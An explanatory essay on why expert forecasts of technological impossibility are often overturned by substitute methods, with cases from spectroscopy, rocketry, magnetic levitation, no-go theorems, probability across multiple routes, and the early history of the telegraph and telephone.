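# Why Expert Forecasts of Technological Impossibility Are Often Overturned by Unforeseen Engineering Substitutes

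## What it means to forecast that something is impossible

An impossibility forecast is a claim that people cannot reach some technical goal, either at all or within a stated period. Scientists and engineers have made such forecasts about electric lighting, aircraft, space rockets and atomic power, and many of the famous ones were wrong. In the most interesting cases, the expert knew the methods of the day and showed by sound reasoning that they could not do the job. The expert then concluded that nobody would ever do it, and was proved wrong when someone succeeded with a different method.

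The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke compiled the best-known collection of these failures in *Profiles of the Future*. The book grew out of essays he began writing for *Playboy* in 1961; Arsov (2025), in *Quotes*, dates the first edition to 1962 and the revisions to 1973, 1982 and 1999. Two chapters cover failed forecasts, one on failures of nerve and the other on failures of imagination. The Fabius Maximus website carries abridged texts of both, titled *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* and *Arthur C. Clarke* respectively. Clarke's list is useful for studying how such forecasts go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do, because he chose the examples for having failed and some famous quotations of this kind have doubtful origins.

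### Four claims under one word

Someone who calls something impossible may mean that a law of nature rules it out, that no known method can do it, that it would cost too much, or that it won't happen for a long time. Each of these claims takes different evidence to refute.

The standard example of something a law of nature rules out is a perpetual motion machine, which would do work forever without fuel and so violate the conservation of energy. The philosopher Isaac Record, in *Technology and Epistemic Possibility*, calls a state of affairs physically possible if the actual laws of nature, as opposed to anyone's current account of them, do not rule it out. One can refute a claim of physical impossibility by overturning the law, which hardly ever happens, or by showing that the law does not cover the case.

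In Prospect's *The impossible made possible*, the physicist Michio Kaku recalls teaching his optics students that nobody could make an object invisible. He based this on Snell's law, which describes how light bends when it passes from one material into another. He argued that light would have to travel faster than relativity allows to bend in the way invisibility requires. But Snell's law, as he applied it, assumes a uniform material. In 2006 physicists at Duke University and Imperial College built a set of rings from copper and other materials, with tiny circuits inside, that deflected microwaves precisely enough to make an object within the rings invisible at those wavelengths. The device was far from a cloak that works in daylight, but it refuted Kaku's claim without requiring any change to relativity.

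A claim that no known method will work is weaker, and it covers only the methods known when it is made, even if the speaker gives no date. Record says that a course of action is technologically possible for a person who has "access to both the material and conceptual means to accomplish it". By this definition, what is possible depends on the person and the time. Stars have fused atomic nuclei for billions of years, so fusion was always physically possible, but experimenters could not study it in the laboratory until they built the machines of the 1950s and 1960s. A single working demonstration, by any method, refutes the forecast that no method will ever be found.

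Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino, an uncharged particle, in 1930. Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that neutrinos pass through matter so easily that detecting one would take a tank of liquid hydrogen 6 million billion miles wide. They concluded that there was "no practically possible way of observing the neutrino". Science News' *Here are the Top 10 times scientific imagination failed* recounts that Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan observed it in the 1950s using nuclear reactors, which emit so many neutrinos that a detector of ordinary size catches a few. Bethe and Peierls were right about how rarely neutrinos interact, but they had not thought of a source that strong, and none existed when they wrote.

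Claims about cost are different because a working machine does not refute them. A few years after the first aeroplanes flew, the astronomer William H. Pickering wrote that even if a machine could carry one or two passengers across the Atlantic, only someone rich enough to own a yacht could afford the trip. His claim held until tickets became affordable. A prediction that a technology will be too expensive can also fail if a customer does not care about the price, as is often the case with governments at war or preparing for it.

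The remaining kind of claim is that something is far off, which can be refuted only by waiting. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had led the American scientific war effort, told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket accurate enough to hit a city was "impossible for many years". Clarke treats this as one of the great blunders. He argues that anyone who knew the atomic bomb weighed five tons could work out that the rocket to carry it would weigh about 200 tons. By his account, the Pentagon largely dropped the idea for almost five years, while the Soviet Union built the rocket and then used it to win the race into space. Sputnik went up in 1957, twelve years after Bush spoke. Because Bush named no date, his critics and defenders can't settle whether he was wrong or roughly right.

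Forecasts often mix these claims. Record's example is a personal trip to the star Alpha Centauri by 2020, which he considers physically possible but technologically and economically impossible. Mixing the claims is fine if the forecaster knows which of them the evidence supports. Experts go wrong when they have good evidence that no known method will work but announce that no method ever will.

### Comte and the composition of the stars

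In the second volume of his *Cours de philosophie positive* (1835), the French philosopher Auguste Comte argued that astronomers could never, by any means, study the chemical composition or mineral structure of a star. He reasoned that we learn about distant bodies through three senses and that only sight reaches the stars, so we cannot answer any question about them that does not come down to visual observation. By looking, he said, astronomers could measure angles and elapsed time, and from those measurements work out shapes, distances, sizes and motions. By the same rule, they could hope to learn that a planet had an atmosphere, how far it extended and how strongly it bent light, but not what gases it contained. Comte also thought the true temperatures of the heavenly bodies would stay unknown forever, though he granted that this limit might strike people as too strict.

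Comte was more careful than his reputation suggests. He warned that it would be rash to fix the limits of knowledge with precision. He also said that when we cannot tell whether a question reduces to visual observation or demands some other kind of inquiry, we should suspend judgement until knowledge advances. He called this habit of mind necessary and unfortunately very rare. He could have applied this rule to the chemistry of the stars, but he did not.

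The answer came twenty-five years later, in 1860, when Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen, two scientists at Heidelberg, described how to identify a metal from the light it gives off in *Chemical Analysis by Observation of Spectra*. They melted a bead of a metal salt onto a platinum wire, held it in a very hot but faint flame, and passed the light through a slit and then a prism, which spread it by colour into a spectrum. Each metal produced its own pattern of bright lines, whose positions stayed the same whichever compound of the metal or type of flame they used. The method was also extremely sensitive. They estimated that the eye could detect less than a three-millionth of a milligram of sodium salt.

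Kirchhoff and Bunsen could extend spectral analysis to the Sun because Kirchhoff had shown that a glowing gas's bright lines turn dark when the gas lies in front of a bright enough source of continuous light. The spectrum of sunlight is full of dark lines, so a chemist can analyse the Sun's atmosphere by looking for substances whose bright lines, in a laboratory flame, fall in the same places. Kirchhoff and Bunsen wrote that it is enough "to see the glowing gas". Four years later, *On the Spectra of Some of the Fixed Stars* (1864), by William Huggins and W. A. Miller, applied the technique to much fainter objects and reported that distance did not make it any less certain. Huggins identified hydrogen, sodium, magnesium and iron in some of the brighter stars.

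Comte's premise still held, since astronomers could study the stars only by sight. Arguably, they were even still measuring angles, because a prism bends each colour by a different amount and Kirchhoff and Bunsen located their lines by turning the prism and reading a scale. But Comte had missed that light carries information about the matter that emits or absorbs it.

Spectroscopy is an example of what the following sections call an engineering substitute: a different method, material, component or physical effect that reaches the same goal without overcoming the obstacle the expert identified. A spacecraft that brought a sample of the Sun back to a laboratory would have overcome Comte's obstacle, whereas the spectroscope made a sample unnecessary. The reactors Reines and Cowan used were also a substitute, because they made detection possible without making neutrinos interact with matter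 any more often than Bethe and Peierls had calculated.

### Clarke's two failures

Clarke divides failed forecasts into failures of imagination and failures of nerve, and he uses Comte to illustrate failures of imagination. In these, the forecaster has gathered the available facts and put them together correctly, but the decisive facts are still undiscovered and he does not admit that they might exist. Clarke finds this fairly forgivable, and he also puts the physicist Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy in this category. He considers a failure of nerve worse, because the forecaster has all the relevant facts and still "cannot see that they point to an inescapable conclusion". His main example is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued against powered flight at about the time the Wright brothers achieved it.

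Clarke analyses another failure of nerve in more detail. In 1926 a professor named A. W. Bickerton argued that shooting a projectile at the Moon was "basically impossible". To escape the Earth's gravity, he wrote, a body needs a speed of seven miles a second, and a gram of matter moving that fast has an energy of 15,180 calories. Nitroglycerin, the most violent explosive he knew of, releases less than 1,500 calories per gram, so it could not lift even itself away from the Earth. Clarke does not dispute the figures, but he replies that the fuel does not have to leave the Earth. A rocket can burn nearly all of it close to the ground, so long as the energy goes into the payload. The tenfold shortfall then means only that each pound of payload needs at least ten pounds of nitroglycerin, and in practice a good deal more because of the weight of the rocket itself. Better fuels also existed. The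 rocket pioneers Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Robert Goddard had pointed this out in print years before, which is why Clarke calls Bickerton's error a failure of nerve.

Clarke drew what he later called his first law from cases like these. It holds that a "distinguished but elderly scientist" can nearly always be trusted when he calls something possible, but is "very probably wrong" to call anything impossible. Clarke defines "elderly" as over thirty in physics, mathematics and astronautics. The law is partly a joke, but Clarke also calls it a "fact of observation", and he does not count the elderly scientists who correctly said that something was impossible. Read literally, the law implies that a senior physicist who rejects a design for a perpetual-motion machine is very probably wrong. Clarke's companion claim, that anything theoretically possible will be achieved "if it is desired greatly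 enough", is even harder to test, because one can always explain a failure by saying that nobody wanted the thing badly enough.

A deeper problem with Clarke's two headings is that they describe the forecaster's character (nerve) or talent (imagination) rather than his argument. Bickerton and Comte each reasoned correctly from a premise that did not have to hold. Bickerton assumed that the explosive must travel with the projectile, and Comte assumed that a chemist must have some access to matter beyond looking at it. Clarke separates the two men because the way round Bickerton's obstacle was already in print, whereas the way round Comte's was not. This difference in what had been published is little evidence of either man's courage.

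Even that difference can be unclear. Clarke excuses Comte, arguing that no one could have imagined the spectroscope. But William Hyde Wollaston had described dark lines in the Sun's spectrum in 1802, and Joseph von Fraunhofer described them again in 1814 and later found such lines in the light of Sirius. The evidence was therefore available when Comte wrote, although nobody yet knew how to interpret it.

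So it seems more useful to examine the argument than the person who makes it. One can ask which obstacle the expert has found, which methods it blocks, and what reason there is to think that every other method would run into it too. It is much less clear whether these questions would have helped before anyone knew what the substitute would be. That is worth finding out, along with how often impossibility forecasts fail and why.

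The answers bear on a current dispute about transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some sceptics argue that present methods cannot produce it. They may be right about those methods, but the history of such forecasts can help us judge how far their conclusion extends beyond them. Optimistic forecasts also fail. In an article of about 1970, Clarke himself predicted that ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by 2001.

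## Why a correct argument about one method does not settle the question

Bickerton, Comte, and Bethe and Peierls worked on very different problems, but their arguments have the same form. Bickerton's case against a Moon shot shows it most clearly:

1. **A law or measurement.** Gram for gram, escaping the Earth takes about ten times the energy that nitroglycerin releases.
2. **A method assumption**, meaning the premise, often unstated, that people must reach the goal in a particular way. Bickerton assumed that the explosive has to leave the Earth along with the projectile.
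3. **A performance target.** The projectile has to reach the Moon.
4. **A contradiction.** On that assumption the explosive falls far short, so the first three statements cannot all hold.

Bickerton's argument shows only that the measurement, the assumed method and the target are incompatible. *Demolishing prejudices to get to the foundations* (2018) explains, for theorems in physics, that assumptions with a false consequence cannot all be true, but logic alone does not determine which to reject. Bickerton trusted the measurement, did not notice his assumption about the method, and gave up the target. Rocket engineers kept the measurement and the target and dropped that assumption. Engineering substitutes generally replace the assumed method in this way, so a successful one is not evidence that the expert got the physics wrong.

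To conclude that nobody will ever reach the goal, the expert must also assume that every method, including those nobody has thought of, runs into the same problem. This second premise is much stronger, though it is sometimes sound. Conservation of energy is a universal limit because it applies to every possible method, whereas the energy content of nitroglycerin limits only methods that use nitroglycerin.

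### Theorems and their assumptions

Physicists face the same problem with no-go theorems. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines a no-go theorem as a formal argument that several assumptions about the physical world cannot all hold if particular predictions of a theory are right, so physicists have to give up at least one of the assumptions. Samuel Earnshaw of Cambridge proved a theorem with a similar structure in 1842, and it appears to rule out magnetic levitation.

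Berry and Geim (1997), in *Of flying frogs and levitrons*, give the exact statement: static electric, magnetic and gravitational forces, in any combination, cannot hold a stationary object in stable equilibrium if its charges, magnets and masses have a fixed configuration. The proof is short. For an object to float stably, a small push in any direction must raise its energy, so that it falls back to where it was. Its energy E must therefore curve upwards along all three axes. But under these forces E obeys Laplace's equation,

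∂²E/∂x² + ∂²E/∂y² + ∂²E/∂z² = 0,

which means that the three curvatures add up to zero. They can't all be positive. If the object is stable up and down, it will slide off sideways.

Geim and his colleagues nevertheless floated a live frog inside an electromagnet. Water is diamagnetic, which means that a magnetic field induces a weak magnetism in it that opposes the field. The frog's magnetism was therefore not fixed, as the theorem requires, but varied with the field around it. Its energy was

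E = mgz + |χ|VB²/2μ₀,

where the first term is the energy of a mass m at height z under gravity g. In the second, V is the frog's volume, χ measures how strongly its tissue responds to the field, B is the field strength and μ₀ is a constant. B² does not obey Laplace's equation. Its three curvatures add up to zero or more, which leaves room for a minimum. Berry and Geim calculated that the magnet needed about 16.5 tesla at its centre to float water, and the objects they tried did float at close to 16. A small plastic sphere stayed up between 69 and 86 millimetres along the magnet's axis, where the theory predicted 67.5 to 87.5.

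Magnetic levitation is also possible in other ways. The Levitron, a toy magnetic top that the inventor Roy Harrigan patented in 1983 against the advice of physicists, hovers because it spins. Engineers can also keep adjusting the current in an electromagnet so that the field is no longer static.

The mathematics that explains the floating frog also shows that some materials cannot float stably in the same way. Paramagnetic materials such as aluminium are attracted to stronger fields, so they could float stably only where B² has a maximum, and it never has one in free space. A few paramagnetic objects did seem to float in the magnet, but the experimenters found that a rising current of air was holding them up. When they blocked it with gauze, the objects slipped against the wall. Earnshaw was right, and his theorem (or a close relative) still rules out stable levitation for static magnets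 and paramagnets.

Earnshaw's critical assumptions were easy to see, but a proof can also depend on an assumption that is not listed. In the 1960s particle physicists hoped to merge the symmetries of space and time, such as the fact that an experiment gives the same result in a different place, with "internal" symmetries that exchange one kind of particle for another. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under five stated conditions, the two kinds of symmetry could coexist but not mix. Dardashti (2021) recounts in *No-Go Theorems* that this was the final blow to the project. Yet by 1974 three groups had mixed them in what is now called supersymmetry. None of the groups was trying to get round the theorem, and their first papers did not mention it. The assumption they had dropped was not among the five. Coleman and Mandula had described symmetries with a standard mathematical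 structure, the Lie algebra, while the three groups, without quite realising it, had used a more general structure that mathematicians had introduced in the mid-1950s.

Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are at first best understood as "go theorems", because they show researchers which assumptions they could try changing. He lists several more theorems that physicists evaded but doesn't count the ones that held, so his list doesn't show how often evasion succeeds. Supersymmetry didn't abolish the original result, either. *Generalization of the Coleman-Mandula Theorem to Higher Dimension* notes that in 1974 other physicists used most of that result's ideas to severely restrict which supersymmetries could exist. Evading the theorem also didn't establish that any of them exist in nature. *Concepts of Symmetry in the Work of Wolfgang Pauli* (2008) left that question to the Large Hadron Collider,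 where physicists have yet to find a supersymmetric particle.

People can also get around an impossibility argument by loosening the target. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch, 2023) compares a theorem's assumptions to the dials of a combination lock, where the theorem shows only that one setting fails to open it. Its example is Arrow's theorem, which proves that no voting rule can satisfy a certain set of fairness conditions for every possible pattern of preferences. In the mid-1990s the US Forest Service had to plan land use around a proposed oil and gas lease with stakeholders who disagreed, and the theorem seemed to rule out a fair way to do this. But the law put the options in a natural order, which excluded the patterns of preference that cause the problem. More importantly, the service needed a plan that people would accept as fair, which is a looser target than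 Arrow's. A forecast that nobody would find a rule meeting all of Arrow's conditions would still have been right. Before counting an old forecast as refuted, one therefore has to check that the later success met the original target.

### Many routes to one goal

A technology fails only if every route to it fails, so a forecast of impossibility depends heavily on how many routes there are. The essayist Gwern Branwen makes this the central point of *Technology Forecasting* (2014). He argues that critics tend to ask whether a particular system might not work, when a forecaster should ask whether any system might. One of his examples is virtual reality. Suppose a convincing headset needs a very sharp image for each eye, and graphics chips cannot draw such images fast enough. A designer can have the headset draw full detail only where the wearer is looking.

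The essay gives no formula, but elementary probability supplies one. Suppose the routes are independent, so that the fate of one tells us nothing about the others, and route i has a chance p_i of working. The chance that they all fail is the product of the individual chances of failure, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − Π(1 − p_i).

If five independent routes to a goal each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. An expert could correctly judge each route very unlikely to work and still be badly wrong to conclude the same about the goal.

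The formula also shows how much a correct argument against one method should change our estimate. Ruling out one of those five routes lowers the total from 41% to 34%. But suppose the leading route has a 50% chance and four minor ones have 3% each. Ruling out the leader then cuts the total from 56% to 11%, which is a large drop but still leaves some chance of success.

Branwen also attacks the opposite mistake, in which a critic breaks a project into steps, gives each a low probability and multiplies them. His example is cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them. Four steps at 10% each give one chance in ten thousand. People have made similar arguments about AI. He objects that the steps are not strictly necessary, since there may be several ways to complete a step or to skip it. A project with four necessary steps, and one way of doing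 each with a 50% chance of success, has a 6% chance overall. With three independent ways of doing each step, again at 50%, each step has an 87.5% chance and the project 59%. Multiplying is still correct for steps that are necessary, provided each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded and includes all the ways of completing that step.

The weakest part of the calculation is independence. Routes often rely on the same materials, the same theory or the same funding, and so they tend to fail together. The extreme case is a shared bottleneck, an obstacle that all the known routes to a goal must pass. Suppose that our five routes all depend on one preliminary breakthrough with a 20% chance, and that each then has a 50% chance of working. Each route still stands at 10%, since 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. But the total is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 19%, which is less than half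 the earlier figure. Adding routes hardly helps:

| Number of routes, each at 10% | Chance of success if independent | Chance of success with the shared bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% |
| 20 | 88% | 20% |

A forecaster who assesses the routes one at a time will find 10% for every route in both columns. To tell the columns apart, the forecaster has to ask what the routes have in common.

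Branwen illustrates this with two proposed ways of producing heavily optimised human genomes. Iterated embryo selection would turn stem cells into eggs and sperm, make embryos, select among them and repeat the cycle for many generations. He thinks there is probably only one effective procedure for the cell conversions, so if that procedure fails, the whole method fails. The alternative is to synthesise a designed genome from scratch, and chemists have many ways of joining the letters of DNA. He bet on synthesis, although embryo selection had a considerable head start.

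### The routes nobody has listed

The calculations so far cover only routes that somebody has thought of. A careful forecaster also reserves some probability for the rest, and this is the catch-all. If we call it c and treat the unlisted routes as independent of the listed ones, the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − c) × Π(1 − p_i).

Now suppose an expert correctly refutes every known route. Every p_i is zero, so P = c, and the forecast that nobody will ever succeed depends only on the catch-all, however good the expert's technical work is. The value of c matters most in this case. With our five independent routes still open, raising c from 5% to 30% moves the total from 44% to 59%. With all five closed, the same change moves the total from 5% to 30%, a sixfold increase.

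We can't estimate c from the list of known routes. Two fields might have identical lists, with identical probabilities, but if one has been searched intensively for a century and the other is a year old, their unlisted routes deserve different probabilities. Evidence about c has to come from outside the list: whether a universal limit applies, how often new methods have turned up in comparable fields, and how many people are looking. None of this gives a precise number, so people may leave c out, which amounts to setting it at zero. Psychologists have found that people working from a list tend to underrate what it omits. Branwen says that omitting routes biases the total downwards, which is right if the other estimates are sound. But an enthusiast who overrates the listed routes can still end up with a total that is too high.

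The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reason why nobody can fill in the missing entries. *The Poverty of Historicism* argues that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and no rational or scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow. The philosopher Richard McDonough summarises the reason for the second claim as, roughly, that predicting future knowledge would require knowing something before coming to know it. If Comte had been able to describe in 1835 how a prism would reveal the chemistry of the Sun, he would have discovered spectral analysis himself. Similarly, once someone can describe an unlisted route in enough detail to assess it, it belongs on the list.

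An expert who says nobody will ever find a method is making a prediction about the growth of knowledge, so Popper's second premise undermines it unless a universal limit backs it up. The premise equally undermines the optimist's prediction that somebody will find a method. New knowledge can also rule methods out. Earnshaw's theorem, for example, showed that people trying to balance static magnets could not succeed.

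So Popper's argument supports uncertainty about c, but gives no reason to think that c is large. It may not even require complete ignorance about c. We can't know the content of a discovery in advance, but we may still have grounds to expect that a large and varied search will find something, much as an insurer can expect fires without knowing which houses will burn. The strength of those grounds depends on the track record of similar searches, which Popper's argument doesn't address.

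### Does this make everything possible?

An obvious objection is that this reasoning would stop us from ever calling a goal impossible, since one can always say that an unlisted route might exist. The physicist Hossenfelder (2010), in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, comes close to accepting this. She argues that a proof about the physical world is no better than its assumptions, and that because nobody can verify those conclusively, we can never be certain that anything is fundamentally impossible. She ends by saying that "there is always reason to hope".

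This seems right as a point about certainty, but it applies equally to a perpetual motion machine and a slightly better battery, so it cannot help a forecaster tell them apart. Forecasters need probabilities, and several things can make success very unlikely even when there are many routes to it.

The strongest arguments for impossibility rest on universal limits, which count against methods nobody has thought of as well as the known ones. Branwen accepts such arguments. He says that a valid case against cryonics would show that the relevant information in the brain is destroyed within minutes or hours of death, because no future method could then recover it. Hossenfelder describes a limit that is nearly as strong. A detector the size of Jupiter, running for the lifetime of the universe, would not register a single graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity, and any improvement would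 make the detector collapse into a black hole. The only obstacle to Bethe and Peierls's hydrogen tank was its size, whereas an attempt to build a better graviton detector runs into a further physical law. Physicists largely responded by proposing to look for other signs of quantum gravity, in particle collisions or in bursts of gamma rays from space.

When methods share a bottleneck, the chance of getting past it limits the total chance of success, as in the table. A sceptic with a good argument about a shared bottleneck is therefore in a much stronger position than one with five separate objections to five methods. The limit holds only if unlisted methods must also get past the bottleneck, and the sceptic needs to give some reason to think so.

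Cost is a softer constraint. The magnet that held up the frog consumed 4 megawatts, which rules out most uses. But Berry and Geim point out that the coils dissipated this power and levitation itself does not need it. A superconducting magnet could keep an object floating without any supply of energy. A substitute can therefore overturn a forecast that something will be too expensive, just as it can overturn a forecast that it won't work. Still, if the goal is a product people will buy, each p_i has to be the chance of success at a price they will pay.

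The deadline also matters, because each p_i has to be the chance of success by a particular date. If each of our five independent routes has a 10% chance of succeeding within thirty years but only a 2% chance within the first five, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41% over the full period and about 10% over the first five years. An expert who says "not within five years" may be right even if a substitute eventually arrives. *Timing Technology*, another essay on Branwen's website, holds that people can foresee progress long before it happens, but that bottlenecks make the exact timing too hard to predict.

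*Technology Forecasting* ends with six questions for forecasters. The first is whether powerful theories, such as thermodynamics or economics, put hard constraints on the whole system. The second is how many ways there are to build each component and whether any step is a bottleneck with no apparent way round it. The other four concern sources of improvement: past trends, falling costs as production grows, cheaper computing, and how much talent has already gone into optimising the technology. The first two are more useful for testing an impossibility forecast because they separate limits on one method from limits on all methods. The questions are less useful for predicting dates. In the third, Branwen suggests extrapolating a trend for twenty years, calling this "a minor error of timing" in the grand scheme of things. But twenty years may determine whether a company should build a factory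 or a government should pass a law.

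## Telegraph, telephone and radio: three limits and how each was passed

Signals weaken as they travel, so experts had good reason to doubt that the telegraph, the telephone and radio could work over long distances. Most of their measurements and calculations were sound, but engineers got messages through without removing the obstacle. They changed the battery and the coil for the telegraph, and added a component to the line for the telephone. Radio crossed the ocean because of a layer in the upper atmosphere that neither the doubters nor the inventor had taken into account.

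### Barlow's 200 feet of wire

In October 1820, soon after the discovery that an electric current deflects a compass needle, the French physicist André-Marie Ampère proposed using the effect for a telegraph. W. B. Taylor writes in the *Memorial of Joseph Henry* that Ampère had tried it through a very long wire, at the suggestion of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, and reported complete success.

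Peter Barlow, a British mathematician and authority on magnetism, tested the idea further. He wrote in *On the Laws of Electro-Magnetic Action* (1825) that the design was obvious and the only remaining question was whether a longer wire would weaken the effect. People had reportedly sent static electricity through four miles of wire with no noticeable loss. If the current from a chemical battery behaved the same way, he thought, the telegraph would certainly work. But he found "such a sensible diminution with only 200 feet of wire" that he immediately judged the scheme impracticable.

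His verdict rested entirely on that single trial. Most of the paper describes a longer investigation he carried out afterwards to learn why the effect weakened and by what rule. He ran 838 feet of copper wire around two frames, placed one compass near each end and one in the middle, and shortened the wire 40 feet at a time. He used a fourth compass to correct for changes in the battery's strength. The middle compass moved about as much as the other two, so the electricity was not leaking away along the wire. The effect seemed to fall roughly with the square root of the wire's length, though Barlow admitted that the discrepancies were too large to be confident.

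The square-root rule was wrong, but it didn't lead to Barlow's verdict, which he had reached earlier. The rule also underestimated how much a longer wire weakens the current. By the rule, a wire a hundred times longer would still give a tenth of the effect. But once the wire accounts for nearly all the resistance in the circuit, making it a hundred times longer leaves only about a hundredth of the current.

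The correct rule is Ohm's law, which Georg Ohm published in Berlin in 1827, two years too late for Barlow. The current equals the total voltage divided by the total resistance, and the total includes the battery's own resistance. For n cells connected in series, each with voltage E and internal resistance r, the current is

I = nE / (nr + R_coil + R_line).

Barlow had lengthened the line but had not considered changing the battery too. Joseph Henry, a teacher at the Albany Academy in New York State, did change it, and published the results in January 1831. According to Taylor, Henry made an electromagnet by winding about 8 feet of copper wire around a small iron horseshoe. With a single cell connected directly, the magnet lifted four and a half pounds. With about 1,060 feet of wire in between, it lifted only half an ounce, which confirmed that the loss Barlow had seen was real.

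Henry then replaced the cell with a trough of 25 smaller cells in series that had the same total area of zinc. The magnet lifted only seven ounces when connected directly to this battery, far less than with the single cell. It lifted eight ounces when connected through the 1,060 feet of wire. Henry suspected that the state of the trough had affected the comparison, since a longer wire should not strengthen a magnet, but he was certain that the wire had weakened it very little, if at all.

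Ohm's law explains both results. Princeton University's *JH Horseshoe Telegraph* puts the resistance of Henry's line at about 5.4 ohms. Suppose that a full-sized cell gives 1 volt, and that its internal resistance and the coil's resistance are each 0.1 ohm. A cell with a twenty-fifth of the zinc gives the same voltage but has roughly 25 times the internal resistance, or 2.5 ohms.

| Battery | Current without the line | Current with the line |
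|---|---|---|
| One full-sized cell | 5.0 A | 0.18 A |
| 25 full-sized cells in series | 9.6 A | 3.1 A |
| 25 small cells in series, with the zinc of one full-sized cell | 0.40 A | 0.37 A |

With one cell, the line multiplies the total resistance by 28 and so cuts the current to 1/28. Twenty-five full-sized cells have more resistance of their own and supply much more voltage, so the same line reduces their current by only two-thirds. Henry's trough corresponds to the last row, where the battery's own resistance is so high that the line barely reduces the current. A magnet's lift isn't proportional to the current, so these figures account for the pattern of his results but not for the exact weights.

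The table also suggests why good experimenters missed this. Without a line, 25 full-sized cells give less than twice the current of one, so the extra cells seem hardly worth adding. Taylor makes a similar point in Barlow's defence. The strongest magnets on a laboratory bench had low-resistance coils, and adding cells did not improve them. That arrangement works best over a few feet but poorly over a long line.

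The same is true of the coil. A magnet's strength depends on the current multiplied by the number of turns, but more turns require more wire, which adds resistance. Suppose ten times as many turns raise the coil's resistance from 0.1 to 1 ohm. With a single cell and no line, the current drops so much that the magnetising effect less than doubles. With 25 full-sized cells and the line, the current falls only from 3.1 to 2.8 amperes, and the effect is nine times as great. Early in 1831 Henry combined a battery of many cells with a magnet wound with a long, fine coil. He strung a mile of wire around a room at the academy, and each time he switched on the current, a pivoted steel bar swung and struck a bell.

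Henry wrote that his finding applied directly to "Mr. Barlow's project" of a telegraph. He later corrected this because Barlow's work had tended to show that a telegraph was impossible.

The report about static electricity and the four miles of wire gave Barlow a clue. A charged jar has a very high voltage, and a battery of many cells has a fairly high one. Barlow took the report as a reason to hope that chemical batteries would do as well. When his own did not, he gave up on the telegraph instead of asking how the two sources differed. Without Ohm's law he could not easily have answered that question, but he could have added cells and repeated the trial.

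### Preece's limit on telephone distance

By the 1850s the telegraph had reached the seabed, where engineers met a different problem. A submarine cable stores electric charge between its copper core and the surrounding water, so each stretch has to fill with charge before the next can respond, and a sharp pulse at one end arrives as a slow swell at the other. The British physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out the theory. If R is the resistance per mile and C the capacity to store charge per mile, then the voltage V at distance x and time t obeys

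∂²V/∂x² = RC ∂V/∂t,

which is also the equation for heat spreading along a metal bar. It follows that the delay is proportional to the cable's total resistance times its total capacity. Both grow with length, so a cable twice as long takes four times as long to respond.

William Preece, a senior engineer at the British Post Office, applied this rule to the telephone in *On the limiting distance of speech by telephone* (1887). He held that the distance at which people could talk over a land line followed "just the same" law as the number of currents a submarine cable could carry in a second. His evidence was a set of experiments from 1853, more than twenty years before the telephone, when he was assistant to the engineer Latimer Clark. The rule became known as the KR law because he wrote capacity as K.

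Preece's law set a limit for any given line, but he did not say that long-distance telephony was impossible. Engineers could raise the limit by lowering the line's resistance or its capacity, though both were expensive. The line that opened between New York and Chicago in 1892 ran 900 miles and used copper wire more than an eighth of an inch thick, weighing about 900 pounds per mile. Thick copper helped less in cables, where the wires lie close together and store much more charge.

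The law left out inductance, the tendency of a circuit to oppose any change in its current because of the magnetic field that the current creates. Preece knew about it. In a paper on the new line between London and Paris, which opened in April 1891, Preece wrote the total delay as

t = L/R + KR,

where L is the inductance. He then argued that in two copper wires twisted around each other and carrying opposite currents the inductance vanishes, so that "we may neglect L in toto as I have done". In this formula inductance can only do harm, since it adds to the delay. According to Grace's Guide, a history of British industry, Preece had already declared inductance bad for clear signalling by 1887, on the basis of inadequate experiments.

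Oliver Heaviside, an English electrical theorist, had reached the opposite conclusion. His equations for a line contain four quantities for each mile, the resistance R, the inductance L, the capacity C and the leakage G through the insulation:

−∂V/∂x = RI + L ∂I/∂t

−∂I/∂x = GV + C ∂V/∂t.

If L and G are both zero, these reduce to Thomson's equation, which describes slow telegraph signals reasonably well but speech poorly, because the effect of inductance grows with frequency. A pair of overhead wires typically has an inductance of about 0.003 henry per mile. At 10 cycles a second, this opposes the current about as much as 0.2 ohm of resistance would, and at 1,000 cycles a second, about as much as 19 ohms. The French section of Preece's line had a resistance of only 1.5 ohms per mile, so at the frequencies of speech the inductance he ignored opposed the current far more than the resistance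 he included.

In Heaviside's equations, the voltage of a steady tone shrinks with distance as e^(−αx). Without inductance or leakage,

α = √(ωRC/2),

where ω is 2π times the frequency. High tones therefore fade faster than low ones. They also travel faster, so that speech arrives both faint and blurred. When the inductance is large enough for ωL to be much greater than R, and leakage is still negligible, the result becomes

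α ≈ (R/2)√(C/L).

The formula no longer contains the frequency, and L is now in the denominator, so adding inductance makes the signal stronger. Every tone now travels at the same speed, 1/√(LC).

Suppose a 30-mile cable has a resistance of 40 ohms per mile and a capacity of 0.08 microfarad per mile, the capacity Preece reported for American paper-insulated wire. Without inductance, about 12% of the voltage reaches the far end at 500 cycles a second, but only 1.4% at 2,000. If we add 0.1 henry per mile, just under 60% arrives at both frequencies. The product KR is the same with and without the added inductance. In practice, adding inductance would raise KR slightly, because the coils that supply it have some resistance.

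Inductance reduces losses because it lets the line carry the same power at a higher voltage and a lower current, and resistance wastes energy in proportion to the square of the current. Henry's battery of many small cells had a similar advantage over his single large cell.

Heaviside also found that a line does not distort signals when R/L = G/C. Ordinary cables have very little leakage and too little inductance, so R/L is much larger than G/C. Engineers could make the ratios equal by letting more current leak, but that would weaken the signal. Adding inductance brings the ratios closer together without weakening the signal.

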